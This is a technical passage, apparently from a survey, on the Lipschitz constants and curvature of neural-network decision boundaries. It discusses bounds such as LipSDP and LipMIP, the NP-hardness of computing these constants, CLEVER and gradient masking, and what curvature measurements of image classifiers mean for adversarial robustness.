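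Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, found that depth can have the opposite effect. They studied networks of tanh units, whose outputs level off at −1 and 1, with random weights and biases. The variance of the weights into each layer is σ_w² divided by the width of the previous layer. If σ_w is large enough, nearby inputs move apart from layer to layer, which they call the chaotic phase. In their usual setting, with σ_w = 4 and a bias standard deviation of 0.3, their formula implies that distances between nearby inputs grow by a factor of about 1.5 per layer.

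In this phase, a simple curve of inputs, such as a circle, becomes exponentially longer with depth. Its curvature settles at a fixed value instead of falling as it would if the curve were only stretched, so the curve makes exponentially many turns. Poole and colleagues also computed the decision boundary's principal curvatures from the Hessian in networks 1,000 units wide, and some of these grew exponentially with depth. They derived the formula for curves but found the growth in the boundary's curvature numerically.

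This is consistent with the theorems. A ReLU network without added constants has no chaotic phase, because larger weights only multiply f by a constant, without moving the boundary. For tanh, we can absorb σ_w = 4 into the activation function, which becomes tanh(4z). Without the random constants, Poole and colleagues' network then satisfies the conditions of Montanari and Wu's theorem. So at any fixed depth, one gradient step still flips the label if the layers are wide enough, even in the chaotic phase.

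A rough calculation for very wide layers shows how both results can hold. The boundary's largest curvature and the gradient norm both grow by a factor of about 1.5 per layer, while the output stays of order one. The distance to the boundary therefore shrinks at the same rate, and the product of distance and curvature stays of order 1/√d, so the plane remains accurate out to the nearest boundary point. After ten layers, that point is roughly 75 times closer than it would be without the growth. A probe radius or perturbation limit that stays fixed as the network gets deeper will eventually exceed the range in which the plane is accurate.

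The calculation takes the width to infinity before the depth, so it may fail for networks that are very deep compared with their width. Montanari and Wu note that a random network's output becomes rougher with depth, so they expect a single gradient step to work less well. Adversarial examples would then be harder to find, but they would still exist if the network gave each label to a fixed share of inputs on a high-dimensional sphere, because almost every point on the sphere would be close to the boundary.

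### What training changes

Bubeck and colleagues regard their theorems as support for the early hypothesis that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. But attackers target trained networks, and training can invalidate each part of the argument. The gradient changes little in a random network partly because the switching units have random signs. Suppose the same 0.6 per cent of units switch, but training has aligned their vectors aᵢwᵢ. With N = 100,000, they could change the gradient by up to p√N, or 1.8, instead of 0.076. Training can also increase the share of units that switch, as it would if kinks are concentrated near the decision boundary. And it can make the margin at the data much larger than order one, which lengthens the step an attacker needs.

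Theorems that allow some training rely on strong assumptions. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) allows arbitrary output weights but keeps the hidden weights random, and still obtains perturbations √d times smaller than a typical input. Montanari and Wu cite a result that fully trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer are not robust if they classify every training example correctly and there are at most about √d examples, or about 55 images for d = 3,072. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether networks stay nearly linear when training starts from random weights.

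Daniely and Schacham tested trained networks, but measured only the distance to the boundary. They trained networks of depth 2 to 8, with 100 units in each hidden layer, to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They scaled every image to length 28, which makes ‖x‖/√d equal to 1. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a distance of a few units. The random-network theorems predict this order of magnitude, but a strongly curved boundary could be just as close.

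## Can the constants be computed for a real network?

A trained network's weights determine K and L, but computing K exactly is intractable in general. Upper bounds on K that scale to large networks can exceed every observed slope by dozens of orders of magnitude.

### Multiplying the layers' norms

A linear layer with weight matrix W stretches a vector by at most ‖W‖, the matrix's largest singular value. ReLU, tanh and softplus units never move two values further apart. For a network with weight matrices W₁, …, W_k, it follows that

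K ≤ ‖W₁‖·‖W₂‖·…·‖W_k‖.

For the margin between two classes, the last matrix is the difference between their rows of output weights. Each norm is cheap to compute. The product is exact only if the direction that one layer stretches most is also the one that the next layer stretches most, which rarely happens. For example, let

f(x) = ReLU(100x₁) + 100·ReLU(x₂) − 1.

The first layer has norm 100 and the output weights (1, 100) have norm just over 100, so the product is about 10,000. But the longest gradient is (100, 100), so K is about 141 and the product is about 71 times too large.

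Here the error comes only from how the weights are scaled. If we set both incoming and both outgoing weights to 10, the network computes the same function and the product falls to 141. But rescaling can't always remove the error. The function ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) equals x₁, so K = 1, yet the product is at least 2 however we rescale the units, because it allows for both units being on at once.

Such errors multiply with depth. In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, Scaman and Virmaux (2018) trained networks with only two inputs, for which a grid search gives K almost exactly. With four layers, the product was 33 and the grid search found 6.6. With ten layers, the product was 19,248 and the grid search found 17. For AlexNet, an early image network, the product was 36 million. They also found that in an idealised network, where each layer has one dominant singular value and the layers'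 directions are random, the product is too large by a factor of about π for every layer of activations.

### Exact computation is NP-hard

Scaman and Virmaux also proved that the difficulty isn't limited to deep networks. Their theorem concerns the following problem: given two matrices M₁ and M₂ and a number ℓ ≥ 0, is the Lipschitz constant of

x ↦ M₂·ReLU(M₁x)

at most ℓ? Distances are Euclidean and x ranges over the whole input space. The problem is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no algorithm answers every case in polynomial time.

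The proof needs only a single output whose weights all equal 1. The gradient is then the sum of the weight vectors of the units that are on. If these vectors are linearly independent, every combination of on and off units occurs for some input, so K is the length of the longest sum of any subset of them. Finding that subset means maximising a convex quadratic function over the corners of a cube, a known NP-hard problem.

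Approximating the Lipschitz constant can be hard too. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) proves this for perturbations measured by the largest coordinate change or by the sum of the absolute changes. The proof assumes the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. Under that assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of s^(1−c) of the true value, for any fixed c > 0, where s is the size of the network's description. Both theorems are about the worst case, and a particular trained network may be much easier.

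### Semidefinite bounds

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, tighten the product by using what is known about each unit. Take two inputs that differ by Δx, and suppose that unit i's input then differs by aᵢ and its output by bᵢ. Because the activation's slope lies between 0 and 1,

bᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ) ≥ 0.

For one hidden layer, where a = W₁Δx, their method LipSDP looks for multipliers λᵢ ≥ 0 and the smallest C such that

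‖W₂b‖² + 2Σλᵢbᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ) ≤ C²‖Δx‖²

for every Δx and every b. For any real pair of inputs the sum can't be negative, so the output changes by at most C‖Δx‖ and K ≤ C. The search is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard software can solve.

With one hidden layer, C is never larger than the product after the best rescaling, so LipSDP gives the correct 141 in the first example. For ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁), it still gives 2 because it treats each unit separately and doesn't account for the fact that the two are never on at the same time.

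Fazlyab and colleagues propose a more accurate variant that links pairs of units, but the lemma behind it is false. Suppose one ReLU's input rises from 0 to 1 and another's from −1 to 0. Both inputs change by 1, but only the first output changes, which violates the lemma's inequality for the pair. The variant is therefore not guaranteed to give an upper bound. The version with one multiplier per unit doesn't have this problem.

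Computing time rises quickly with network size. The computation took 28 seconds for a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units and 12 minutes for one with 3,000 units. To handle 500 layers of 100 units, the researchers split the network into blocks of five layers and multiplied the blocks' bounds, which brings back some of the looseness of the product bound.

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation required. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) splits the one large matrix constraint into an equivalent set of smaller ones. According to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), methods based on LipSDP still scale much worse than the product of norms. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) describes two ways to address this.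 ECLipsE constructs a valid but not necessarily optimal solution, and in experiments its bounds are nearly as tight as LipSDP's. EP-LipSDP turns the program into an eigenvalue problem with the same optimum. Even an exact solution to LipSDP gives a loose bound on the Lipschitz constant.

### Local and exact constants

Computing a certified distance requires K only near one input, where many units can't switch between on and off. Bound propagation starts with a box around the input and computes, layer by layer, an interval that contains each unit's value. If the interval excludes zero, the unit stays on or stays off throughout the box. The method assumes that every other unit could be on or off independently, and works back through the layers to bound the gradient. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) combines the two approaches by using the reachable values to narrow each unit's range of slopes.

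Jordan and Dimakis's method, LipMIP, computes the local Lipschitz constant exactly. It encodes the network and its backpropagated gradient as a mixed-integer program, with binary variables for whether each unit is on or off. A solver then finds the largest gradient norm in the box. This can take exponential time, but stopping the solver early still gives a valid upper bound.

Backpropagation can return a wrong gradient at a kink. The function 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals x everywhere, but PyTorch computes its slope at zero as 2 instead of 1. Jordan and Dimakis prove that this can happen only for a set of weights with zero volume.

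They used the exact values to check other methods on two kinds of network with 60 or 70 hidden units. The digit networks distinguish 1s from 7s, and the box lets each pixel change by up to 0.1. For the synthetic data, the box is the whole unit cube.

| Method | Guarantee | Time, digits | Error, digits | Error, synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gradient at random points | lower bound | 0.3 s | −42% | −33% |
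| CLEVER, an estimate from samples | none | 21 s | −37% | +28% |
| LipMIP | exact | 69 s | 0 | 0 |
| LipMIP's linear relaxation | upper bound | 0.2 s | +39% | +362% |
| Bound propagation (FastLip) | upper bound | 0.002 s | +63% | +388% |
| LipSDP | upper bound | 21 s | +114% | +39% |
| Product of norms | upper bound | under 0.001 s | +213% | +997% |

Bound propagation did well on the small boxes, where many units can't switch, and badly on the whole cube. LipSDP did well on the whole cube and badly on the small boxes, but it bounds the global Euclidean constant, so comparing its bound with a local constant in a different norm puts it at a disadvantage.

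Exact methods are limited to small networks. In *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023) bound the constant with a semidefinite program and add a test that can confirm when the bound is exact. They report that these programs become intractable with hundreds of ReLUs, so they replace the network with a smaller one that behaves identically near the chosen input.

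### Forty orders of magnitude

For large image networks, the product of norms is often the only upper bound anyone can compute. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) trained ResNet50, a 50-layer network, on ImageNet and computed the norm of its matrix of first derivatives at 200,000 images. The product was about 40 orders of magnitude larger than the largest of these norms, which is the steepest slope they found. Before training, the product was already around 10²⁷. A certified distance based on the product would be far smaller than any change ordinary computer arithmetic can represent.

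The true K lies in between, and Khromov and Singh argue that it is close to the observed slopes. In a problem with two inputs, the largest slope was 136 at the training points and 144 at a million points across the whole input region, while the product was 389. The slope was steepest near the decision boundary, which ran close to the training points. For a smaller ImageNet network, they took the 1,000 images with the steepest slopes and measured the slope at a million mixtures of them. These slopes were higher than at ordinary images, but less than twice as high.

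This is good evidence about typical slopes near the data, but it doesn't rule out rare steep places, which attackers look for.

Training changes K considerably. The largest observed slope grew 40-fold during training in a fully connected network with a hidden width of 65,536, and 63-fold in one with a width of 256. Constants derived for random weights therefore don't apply to trained networks, even very wide ones.

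### Attention has no global constant

In networks that use dot-product self-attention, K may not exist. A vision transformer, for instance, cuts an image into patches and represents each as a vector, called a token. An attention layer replaces every token with a weighted average of all the tokens, and the weights depend on dot products between tokens. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that this operation isn't Lipschitz in any p-norm.

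The cause is visible with tokens that are single numbers. The new value of token i is

yᵢ = Σⱼ pⱼxⱼ, with weights pⱼ proportional to exp(a·xᵢxⱼ).

If xᵢ = 0, all N weights are equal whatever the other tokens are. Differentiating at that point gives

∂yᵢ/∂xᵢ = a·Var(x) + 1/N,

where Var(x) is the variance of the tokens. A small change in xᵢ shifts weight from one end of the range to the other, and there is no limit to how far apart the ends can be. With a = 1 and the tokens 0, s and −s, the slope is 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100.

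The constant K becomes finite if all tokens lie in a fixed ball. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) shows that it then grows at most in proportion to √n, where n is the number of tokens. In special arrangements, such as the one with a token at exactly zero, the slope grows with the square of the ball's radius. In almost all others, the slope stops depending on the radius once the tokens are large, because the attention weights then concentrate on a single token. If all the tokens are equal, the slope can be as low as 1 for any n.

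*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that bounding the tokens is no real limitation, since actual inputs are always bounded. K therefore exists for those inputs. Attention is also infinitely differentiable, so L is finite on a closed, bounded set of tokens. This doesn't show how large K is, however, and Khromov and Singh gave only observed slopes for their vision transformer because the product of global layer constants doesn't exist there.

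### Bounding the second derivatives

For L, *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* supplies a rule that works layer by layer. Let q be the earlier part of a network and p the later part. With Euclidean distances, the derivative of p(q(x)) has Lipschitz constant

L ≤ K_p·L_q + L_p·K_q².

The first term is the curvature of q multiplied by the slope of p. The second term contains K_q twice because q scales both the change in p's input and the resulting change in the gradient.

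Any error in K is therefore roughly squared in the bound on L. For ten layers of softplus units with β = 1, each with a weight matrix of norm 2, the bound on K is 1,024 and the bound on L is about 520,000. Even if the gradient norm at a boundary point were as large as 1,024, these bounds would guarantee a tangent-ball radius of only 0.002.

The paper tightens the constants by fixing one of the two points in the definition of a Lipschitz constant at the input x. Distance bounds remain valid because they only compare x with other points. For tanh, this anchored constant is below 0.582 at x = 2, while the global constant is 1. The corresponding rule for L also replaces one factor of K_q with the size of q's derivative at x.

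Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, start from an exact formula for the Hessian. With σ as the activation function, it is a sum over all hidden units:

∇²f = Σ qᵢσ″(zᵢ)∇zᵢ∇zᵢᵀ,

where zᵢ is the unit's input and qᵢ is the rate at which f changes with its output. These terms are the smooth counterparts of the gradient jumps in a ReLU network. With one hidden layer, only σ″(zᵢ) depends on x. Setting each term to its largest and then its smallest possible value gives two fixed matrices, whose eigenvalues bound those of the Hessian everywhere. Deeper networks need looser bounds.

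### When the curvature certificate is exact

Suppose no eigenvalue of the Hessian is below −L₋, where L₋ > 0 may be smaller than L. Singla and Feizi's certificate minimises

½‖y − x‖² + ηf(y)

over all y, for a number η between 0 and 1/L₋. In that range the expression is convex, so its minimum is easy to find. On the boundary f(y) = 0, so the minimum can't exceed r²/2, where r is the distance from x to the boundary. Every η thus gives a lower bound on r, and the certificate uses the best one. It is at least as large as the bound from m, g and L at x alone, but computing it takes an iterative search.

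If the minimising point y lies on the boundary, it is the nearest boundary point and the certificate equals r. At such a point the derivative of the expression vanishes, so

y − x = −η∇f(y), and hence r = ηg ≤ g/L₋,

with g measured at y. Conversely, if the nearest boundary point is within g/L₋ of x, the choice η = r/g makes the certificate exact. In geometric terms, the tangent ball on the correct side must be large enough to reach its centre past x, or exactly to it.

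On networks with two, three and four layers trained on handwritten digits, the certificate was exact in 44, 23 and 20 per cent of cases, respectively. In those cases, a computed bound proves that the boundary bends gently enough over the whole distance to the input, so this does not have to be assumed. The percentage may fall because the bound on L gets looser with depth, although the boundaries themselves may also bend more.

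Singla and Feizi found that the curvature bounds can become large, especially in deep networks, unless training penalises them. With the penalty, they certified 70, 58 and 53 per cent of the digits for the three depths, compared with about 45 per cent for networks trained with interval bounds.

### Estimating K from samples

Sampling avoids the looseness of these bounds but gives up the guarantee. CLEVER, which *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* introduced in 2018, draws batches of random points from a ball around the input and computes the gradient norm of the score difference at each point. It records the largest norm in each batch and fits an extreme-value distribution with a finite upper end to these maxima. That upper end is the estimate of the local K, and dividing the margin by it gives the estimated safe distance.

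A sampled maximum gives only a lower bound on K, since a steeper point may lie between the samples. CLEVER's extrapolated estimate can be above or below the true value, and Jordan and Dimakis's tests found both. When the estimate is too low, the distance computed from it is longer than the true K can justify.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objects that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." Gradient masking occurs when adversarial examples exist but a network's gradients don't help to find them. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) points out that defences based on masking defeat particular attacks without removing the weakness. Goodfellow argues that masking makes CLEVER fail in the same way as it makes an attack fail.

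For example, let f be a one-dimensional function that equals 1 up to x = 0.5, then falls to −1 within a distance of 0.000001 and stays there. If we sample a hundred thousand random points between −1 and 1, there is only a 5 per cent chance that any of them lands on the slope. If none does, every sampled gradient is zero and the estimated distance from the origin to the boundary is infinite, although the true distance is half a unit.

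The reply, *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), argues that the flattening of probabilities that defensive distillation relies on doesn't affect CLEVER, because CLEVER uses logits. It also argues that CLEVER samples many perturbed images, so some are likely to fall outside a small region of masked gradients around the original. It accepts that layers without a useful derivative remain a concern. For example, if the network rounds its inputs, the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

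Using the logits deals with the case of distillation, but the argument about escaping is weaker in high dimensions. If the ball's radius equals the distance to the nearest boundary point and d = 3,072, the chance that a random point in the ball gets even halfway to the boundary in that direction is below 1 in 10¹⁹⁰. The sampling therefore misses the slope where the label changes, which is where K is largest if the network is flat near the data and steep near its boundary.

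Samples can still refute an assumed constant. If an analysis assumes K = 5 near an image, a single gradient of length 8 there disproves it. Two nearby points disprove an assumed L if their gradients differ by more than L times the distance between the points.

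## How curved are the boundaries of trained networks?

A bound on L must hold throughout a region and in every direction, so measuring curvature at a single boundary point is much easier. One finds the point, computes the gradient and Hessian of f there, and takes the eigenvalues of PHP/g. A CIFAR-10 image yields 3,071 principal curvatures. They describe the boundary only at that point, so they can't replace L in a theorem, but they do show what kind of surface trained networks have.

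The direction in which a boundary bends matters, as well as how sharply it bends. Below, a boundary bends towards the input if it curves around the input, like the wall of a bowl, and away from the input if it curves around the rival class. Most papers on trained networks give bending towards the input a positive sign, but PHP/g gives it a negative one.

### Flat in most directions

*Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) examined two early convolutional networks, LeNet and NiN, trained on CIFAR-10. The researchers computed the principal curvatures of the decision boundary at the point nearest each of 1,000 validation images, then averaged them across images. Most of the curvatures were close to zero, but a few were clearly positive or negative.

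To test whether different images share the curved directions, they then pooled the most curved directions at 100 training images, extracted the main components, and measured the boundary's curvature along them near each of 1,000 new images. On LeNet, the boundary was far more curved along the leading components than along random directions.

LeNet was also much more sensitive to noise in the subspace spanned by the first 200 shared directions than to noise perpendicular to it. Fawzi and colleagues link this sensitivity to curvature, but a flat boundary could produce much of it. On average, 64 per cent of an adversarial perturbation's length lay in this subspace, compared with 25 per cent for random noise. The perturbation points along the boundary's normal, so the subspace contains an unusually large part of the normal. A random vector in the subspace therefore moves about three times as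 far towards a flat boundary as one of equal length perpendicular to it.

In a companion paper, *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) give better evidence that curvature matters. They studied single perturbations that change the labels of most images. On LeNet, they averaged the projected Hessians PHP at 100 boundary points and kept the leading eigenvectors, along which the boundary bends towards the inputs. Random vectors from this small subspace changed the labels of nearly 85 per cent of unseen images, at a fifth of the length that ordinary random noise needs to change most of the labels. Vectors from a subspace built from the boundary's normals did worse.

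The 85 per cent figure is hard to explain if each image has only one flat boundary, because a random vector would point away from that boundary half the time and so could fool at most half the images on average. With ten classes, though, each image has up to nine boundaries, and a vector that points away from one may cross another.

A little bending goes a long way here. Suppose the boundary is at distance r and bends towards the input with a curvature of size κ. A step at right angles to the shortest perturbation never reaches a flat boundary, but it reaches this one after about

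r√(2/(κr)),

which is 4.5r for κr = 0.1. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues prove a version for a single vector and many images. If the boundary bends this much in every direction of a shared 100-dimensional subspace, their bound is about 9.4r for a vector that fools 90 per cent of images. Random noise needs about 55r to reach a flat boundary when d = 3,072.

### Which way does it bend on average?

Fawzi and colleagues found that the boundary near natural images bends away from the input on average. Their text and detection algorithm are consistent with this, but their summary table has the opposite signs. Subtracting the two logits in the other order would explain the difference.

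When an attacker pushes an image just across the boundary, the sign of the curvature should flip because the image is now on the other side of the same surface. The sign was the same for 94 to 97 per cent of original images and the opposite for 93 to 96 per cent of perturbed images. On ImageNet photographs, a detector based on the sign was more than 95 per cent accurate for GoogLeNet at the best threshold. It became less accurate when the researchers made the perturbations two or five times longer, because the curvature was then measured farther from the boundary.

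Measuring curvature at the nearest boundary points introduces some asymmetry. At such a point, as at any local minimum of the distance, the boundary can't bend towards the input more sharply than a sphere of radius r around the input, but it can bend away by any amount. So one sign of curvature can be more common in a sample of nearest points even if it isn't on the boundary as a whole.

### Measurements on a smooth ResNet-50

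Many image networks use ReLU units, so their logits have zero second derivatives almost everywhere. According to Paiton and colleagues, the earlier measurements used finite differences for this reason. They instead trained networks with ELU units, which have a usable second derivative and hardly changed the accuracy.

The experiment used two ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one normally and one on adversarial examples with perturbations of length up to 0.5. For each test image, an optimiser searched for a short perturbation that changes the label and keeps every pixel within its permitted range. It then searched for more, each at right angles to all the earlier ones, up to a total of 50 perturbations. The curvature analysis used 50 images, five from each class, and the first ten perturbation directions for each image.

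The main results are comparisons, since the paper plots the curvatures without listing them:

- Every boundary point had curvatures of both signs.
- The boundary was more curved within the subspaces spanned by the adversarial directions than within random subspaces.
- The average curvature was larger at boundary points close to an image than at points on the boundary between two test images.
- The adversarially trained network had flatter boundaries, especially near the images. In random subspaces, the two networks differed less.
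- Near the images, the normally trained network's boundary bent away from the input on average, as Fawzi and colleagues' text has it.

A larger network, WideResNet-70-16, had largely the same pattern, although that check required so much computation that it covered only ten images, with eight directions each. Networks trained on MNIST digits mostly followed the pattern too, with smaller curvatures overall. The adversarially trained digit network, however, had more curvature in its adversarial subspaces than its CIFAR-10 counterpart. The paper leaves ReLU networks to future work.

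A mostly flat surface should produce part of the contrast between adversarial and random subspaces. If only a few of the 3,071 directions are strongly curved, a random subspace contains very little of each. How the optimiser chooses its directions also matters, because a direction perpendicular to the shortest perturbation can reach the boundary only if the boundary isn't a single plane.

### A test of flatness from distances alone

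This last fact allows a rough check that needs no Hessian. Suppose the boundary is a plane at distance r from the input, and perpendicular directions 1, 2, 3, … reach it at distances r₁, r₂, r₃, …. The component of the plane's unit normal along direction k is r/r_k, so

(r/r₁)² + (r/r₂)² + (r/r₃)² + … ≤ 1.

Paiton and colleagues tabulate how many images keep their label after a step of a given length along each direction. For the normally trained network, moving along the first direction crossed the boundary within a distance of 0.1 for 46 of 100 images and within 0.25 for 98. Along the tenth direction, the counts were 12 and 89. Interpolating gives a median distance to the boundary of about 0.11 along the first direction and 0.17 along the tenth. With those values, the first ten terms of the sum add up to at least 4.7, so a single plane can't explain the distances.

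If all the scores were linear, each of the nine rival classes would have its own flat boundary and could supply one direction. An exact search would then find at most nine directions, ignoring the limits on pixel values. The optimiser found 50 for every CIFAR-10 image. Its searches are approximate, but the boundary would usually be very far away along a tenth direction produced only by small search errors. The boundary must therefore bend, either within a single pair of classes or where several classes meet.

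How much bending would this take? A circular arc around the input that crosses one axis at r and a perpendicular one at t has

κr = 2/(1 + (t/r)²).

For the median distances this is about 0.6. The adversarially trained network's medians are about 0.84 and 1.5, which give about 0.5. Both figures are calculated as if all the bending came from a smooth arc, although some of it comes from corners where the boundaries with different rival classes meet. Corners may also explain how the boundary can surround an input while bending away from it on average at the measured points, since the curvature of a boundary between two classes doesn't include corners.

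### An extra zero on the sphere

Paiton and colleagues argue that earlier researchers used the wrong curvature formula. They criticize Poole and colleagues, among others, who take the eigenvalues of PHP/g with P = I − nnᵀ, the same formula as in the derivation above. They object that a boundary in d dimensions has only d − 1 principal curvatures, while this matrix has d eigenvalues. They add that projecting the Hessian can restrict the directions but can't correct the values.

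Their evidence comes from a test on spheres of radius ρ, which are level sets of F(x) = ‖x‖² and have every principal curvature equal to 1/ρ. They average the absolute differences between the computed eigenvalues and 1/ρ. At radius 0.1, Poole and colleagues' formula has an average error of 5.0 in two dimensions, 2.0 in five and 1.0 in ten.

These errors have a simple cause. As in the earlier check on a sphere, PHP/g has d − 1 eigenvalues of the correct size, 1/ρ, and one equal to zero, which belongs to the normal n. Counting that zero as a curvature produces an error of 1/ρ in one of d values, or an average of

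1/(dρ).

All nine errors in the paper's table for this formula match this expression. Poole and colleagues count only d − 1 of the eigenvalues as principal curvatures. This excludes the zero eigenvalue, and leaving it out removes the error.

Once the coordinates are aligned with the normal, Paiton and colleagues' formula agrees with Poole and colleagues' except for the sign convention. Paiton and colleagues' other test, on a hyperboloid, multiplies the principal curvatures together. A single extra zero among the curvatures makes the product zero, so the reported error of 0.0014 may be the product's true value.

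The complaint about a second formula is justified. They attribute to a 2019 thesis by Moosavi-Dezfooli the matrix

P = I − ∇F∇Fᵀ,

with the gradient not scaled to length 1. Fawzi and colleagues' preprint prints the same expression. It is a projection only if g = 1. On a sphere of radius 1, where g = 2, it gives the normal direction an eigenvalue of 9 instead of 0, and when d = 2 the average error is 4.

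Paiton and colleagues report an error of 24 for that case. Their nine results for this formula match, up to rounding in the last digit, what a program would produce if it subtracted the number g² from every entry of the identity matrix instead of subtracting the matrix ∇F∇Fᵀ. The test therefore seems to exaggerate the formula's fault, but the formula as printed would still fail the test.

The error affected the 2017 measurements only if the researchers' code also scaled the gradient incorrectly, which the printed formula can't show. Even the faulty P gives the right second derivative along any chosen tangent direction, because ∇F∇Fᵀ maps tangent vectors to zero. But the eigenvalues could be wrong, because terms from the normal direction can mix with the others and grow with g⁴.

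The universal-perturbation paper measures an "average curvature" that is a second derivative of f without the division by g. Its sign correctly shows which way the boundary bends, but its size also depends on the scale of the logits.

### The loss has curvature of its own

Attack papers often work with the training loss instead of the margin. Liu and colleagues, for example, analyse DPAttack through the gradient of the classification loss. In this setting, the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian can seem to measure how curved the boundary is. The 2018 paper on curvature regularisation, discussed earlier for its theorem about quadratic functions, also studies the Hessian of the loss.

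Let p be the vector of class probabilities and J the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the logits. The Hessian of the cross-entropy loss is

Jᵀ(diag p − ppᵀ)J + Σⱼ (pⱼ − yⱼ)∇²Fⱼ,

where yⱼ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. The first part comes from the curvature of the softmax and the second from that of the logits. In a ReLU network the second part is zero almost everywhere, so the whole Hessian is

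Jᵀ(diag p − ppᵀ)J.

It contains first derivatives of the network and no information about where its boundary bends.

With two classes, it simplifies further to p(1 − p)∇f∇fᵀ, where p is now the probability of the correct class. Its only nonzero eigenvalue is p(1 − p)g², and the corresponding eigenvector is normal to the boundary, the one direction that P removes. If the logit difference is linear with g = 10, the boundary is a plane, but the largest eigenvalue is 25 on the boundary and 0.66 where the logit difference is 5. Multiplying the logits by ten would raise the value on the boundary to 2,500 without moving the boundary.

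For a smooth network with two classes, the boundary's curvature can still be computed from the loss by projecting the loss's Hessian onto the tangent plane and dividing by the length of the loss's gradient. The projection removes the softmax term, and on the boundary the result equals −PHP/g, with a minus sign because the loss rises as the margin falls. With more classes, this is only approximate near a boundary where a third class has a noticeable probability.

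### Finite differences measure bending over a distance

To measure curvature without second derivatives, an analyst can compare gradients at two points. For a unit tangent direction u and a step of length h, the estimate is

κ_h = (∇f(x + hu) − ∇f(x))·u/(hg).

If f is smooth, κ_h approaches the true curvature along u as h shrinks. In a ReLU network, κ_h is the sum of the gradient jumps between the two points divided by the distance between them, so its value depends on h.

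The parabola made of straight segments shows how much. Its kinks are 0.01 apart, and the gradient jumps by 0.01 at each one. The smooth parabola has curvature 1 near its lowest point, and the table gives the size of κ_h there for two starting points.

| Step h | From the middle of a segment | From 0.0005 before a kink |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.004 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

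Only the longest step measures how the overall shape bends. A very short step almost always gives an estimate of zero, but it gives a huge one when it crosses a kink.

The curvature estimate κ_h depends on the step size h for smooth networks too. For the wedge with a tip rounded by softplus units (β = 100), the estimate at the tip is 50 for h = 0.001, 10 for h = 0.1 and 1 for h = 1. Each value correctly describes the boundary at a different distance. Very short steps also amplify rounding errors. If the computed gradients have a relative error of 10⁻⁶, the error in κ_h is about 10⁻⁶/h, or 0.1 at h = 0.00001.

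Curvature in ReLU networks can also be defined by the angle between neighbouring flat pieces of the boundary. *The Geometry of Deep Networks* (2019) uses this dihedral angle and points out that it doesn't depend on the units' biases. The paper also argues that the boundary bends more where few units are on. But the angle doesn't account for distance. If we halve the spacing of the parabola's segments, each angle halves too, although the overall shape stays almost the same. An analyst needs the total turning per unit of distance, which does depend on the biases, because they determine where the kinks lie.

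The choice of h should depend on the use. For an attacker's probes, h should be close to the probe radius δ, and for an estimate of the nearest boundary point, it should be close to r. With random noise, the relevant sideways distance is about r√d. One can also measure the surface directly by moving a distance t sideways along the tangent plane, finding the boundary by binary search along the normal, and recording its height s above or below the plane. The curvature over that distance is about 2s/t². Once the plane is known, this method requires only labels, and it works even if the boundary has kinks.

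### The number that matters is curvature times distance

At a sideways distance t, the boundary is about κt²/2 from its tangent plane. Compared with the input's distance r from the boundary, this displacement is

(κr/2)·(t/r)².

So κr determines how good the plane is for an input at distance r. A curvature of 10 is harmless if r is 0.001 and serious if r is 0.1. Unlike the other measures, κr also doesn't depend on how anyone scales the logits or pixels:

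| Measure | Value for a flat boundary | Logits multiplied by 10 | Pixels stored as 0–255 instead of 0–1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues of PHP | 0 | × 10 | ÷ 65,025 |
| Eigenvalues of PHP/g | 0 | unchanged | ÷ 255 |
| Largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian (two-class ReLU network, on the boundary) | g²/4 | × 100 | ÷ 65,025 |
| Curvature times distance, κr | 0 | unchanged | unchanged |

The theorem of Moosavi-Dezfooli et al. uses the right quantity because it multiplies the Hessian by r/g, but their experiments leave that factor out. Fawzi et al. and Paiton et al. had both κ and r for every boundary point nearest to an image, but they report the two separately instead of multiplying them for each image. The comparison of perpendicular directions gives κr directly, averaged over a distance comparable to r. Singla and Feizi's certificate limits only how much the boundary bends towards the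 input, with κr at most 1 wherever the certificate is exact.

Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training makes the boundary flatter, but it also moves the boundary away from the input, from a median distance of about 0.11 to about 0.84. κr therefore falls only if the curvature falls by a factor of more than seven, and the rough estimates of κr from perpendicular directions, 0.6 and 0.5, suggest that it changes little. The plane may be hardly more accurate at the input's distance than before. For a label-only attacker with a fixed probe radius δ, the lower curvature is a clear gain, because bending displaces the boundary by only κδ²/2, which doesn't depend on r.

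## Can a network be trained or built to satisfy the assumptions?

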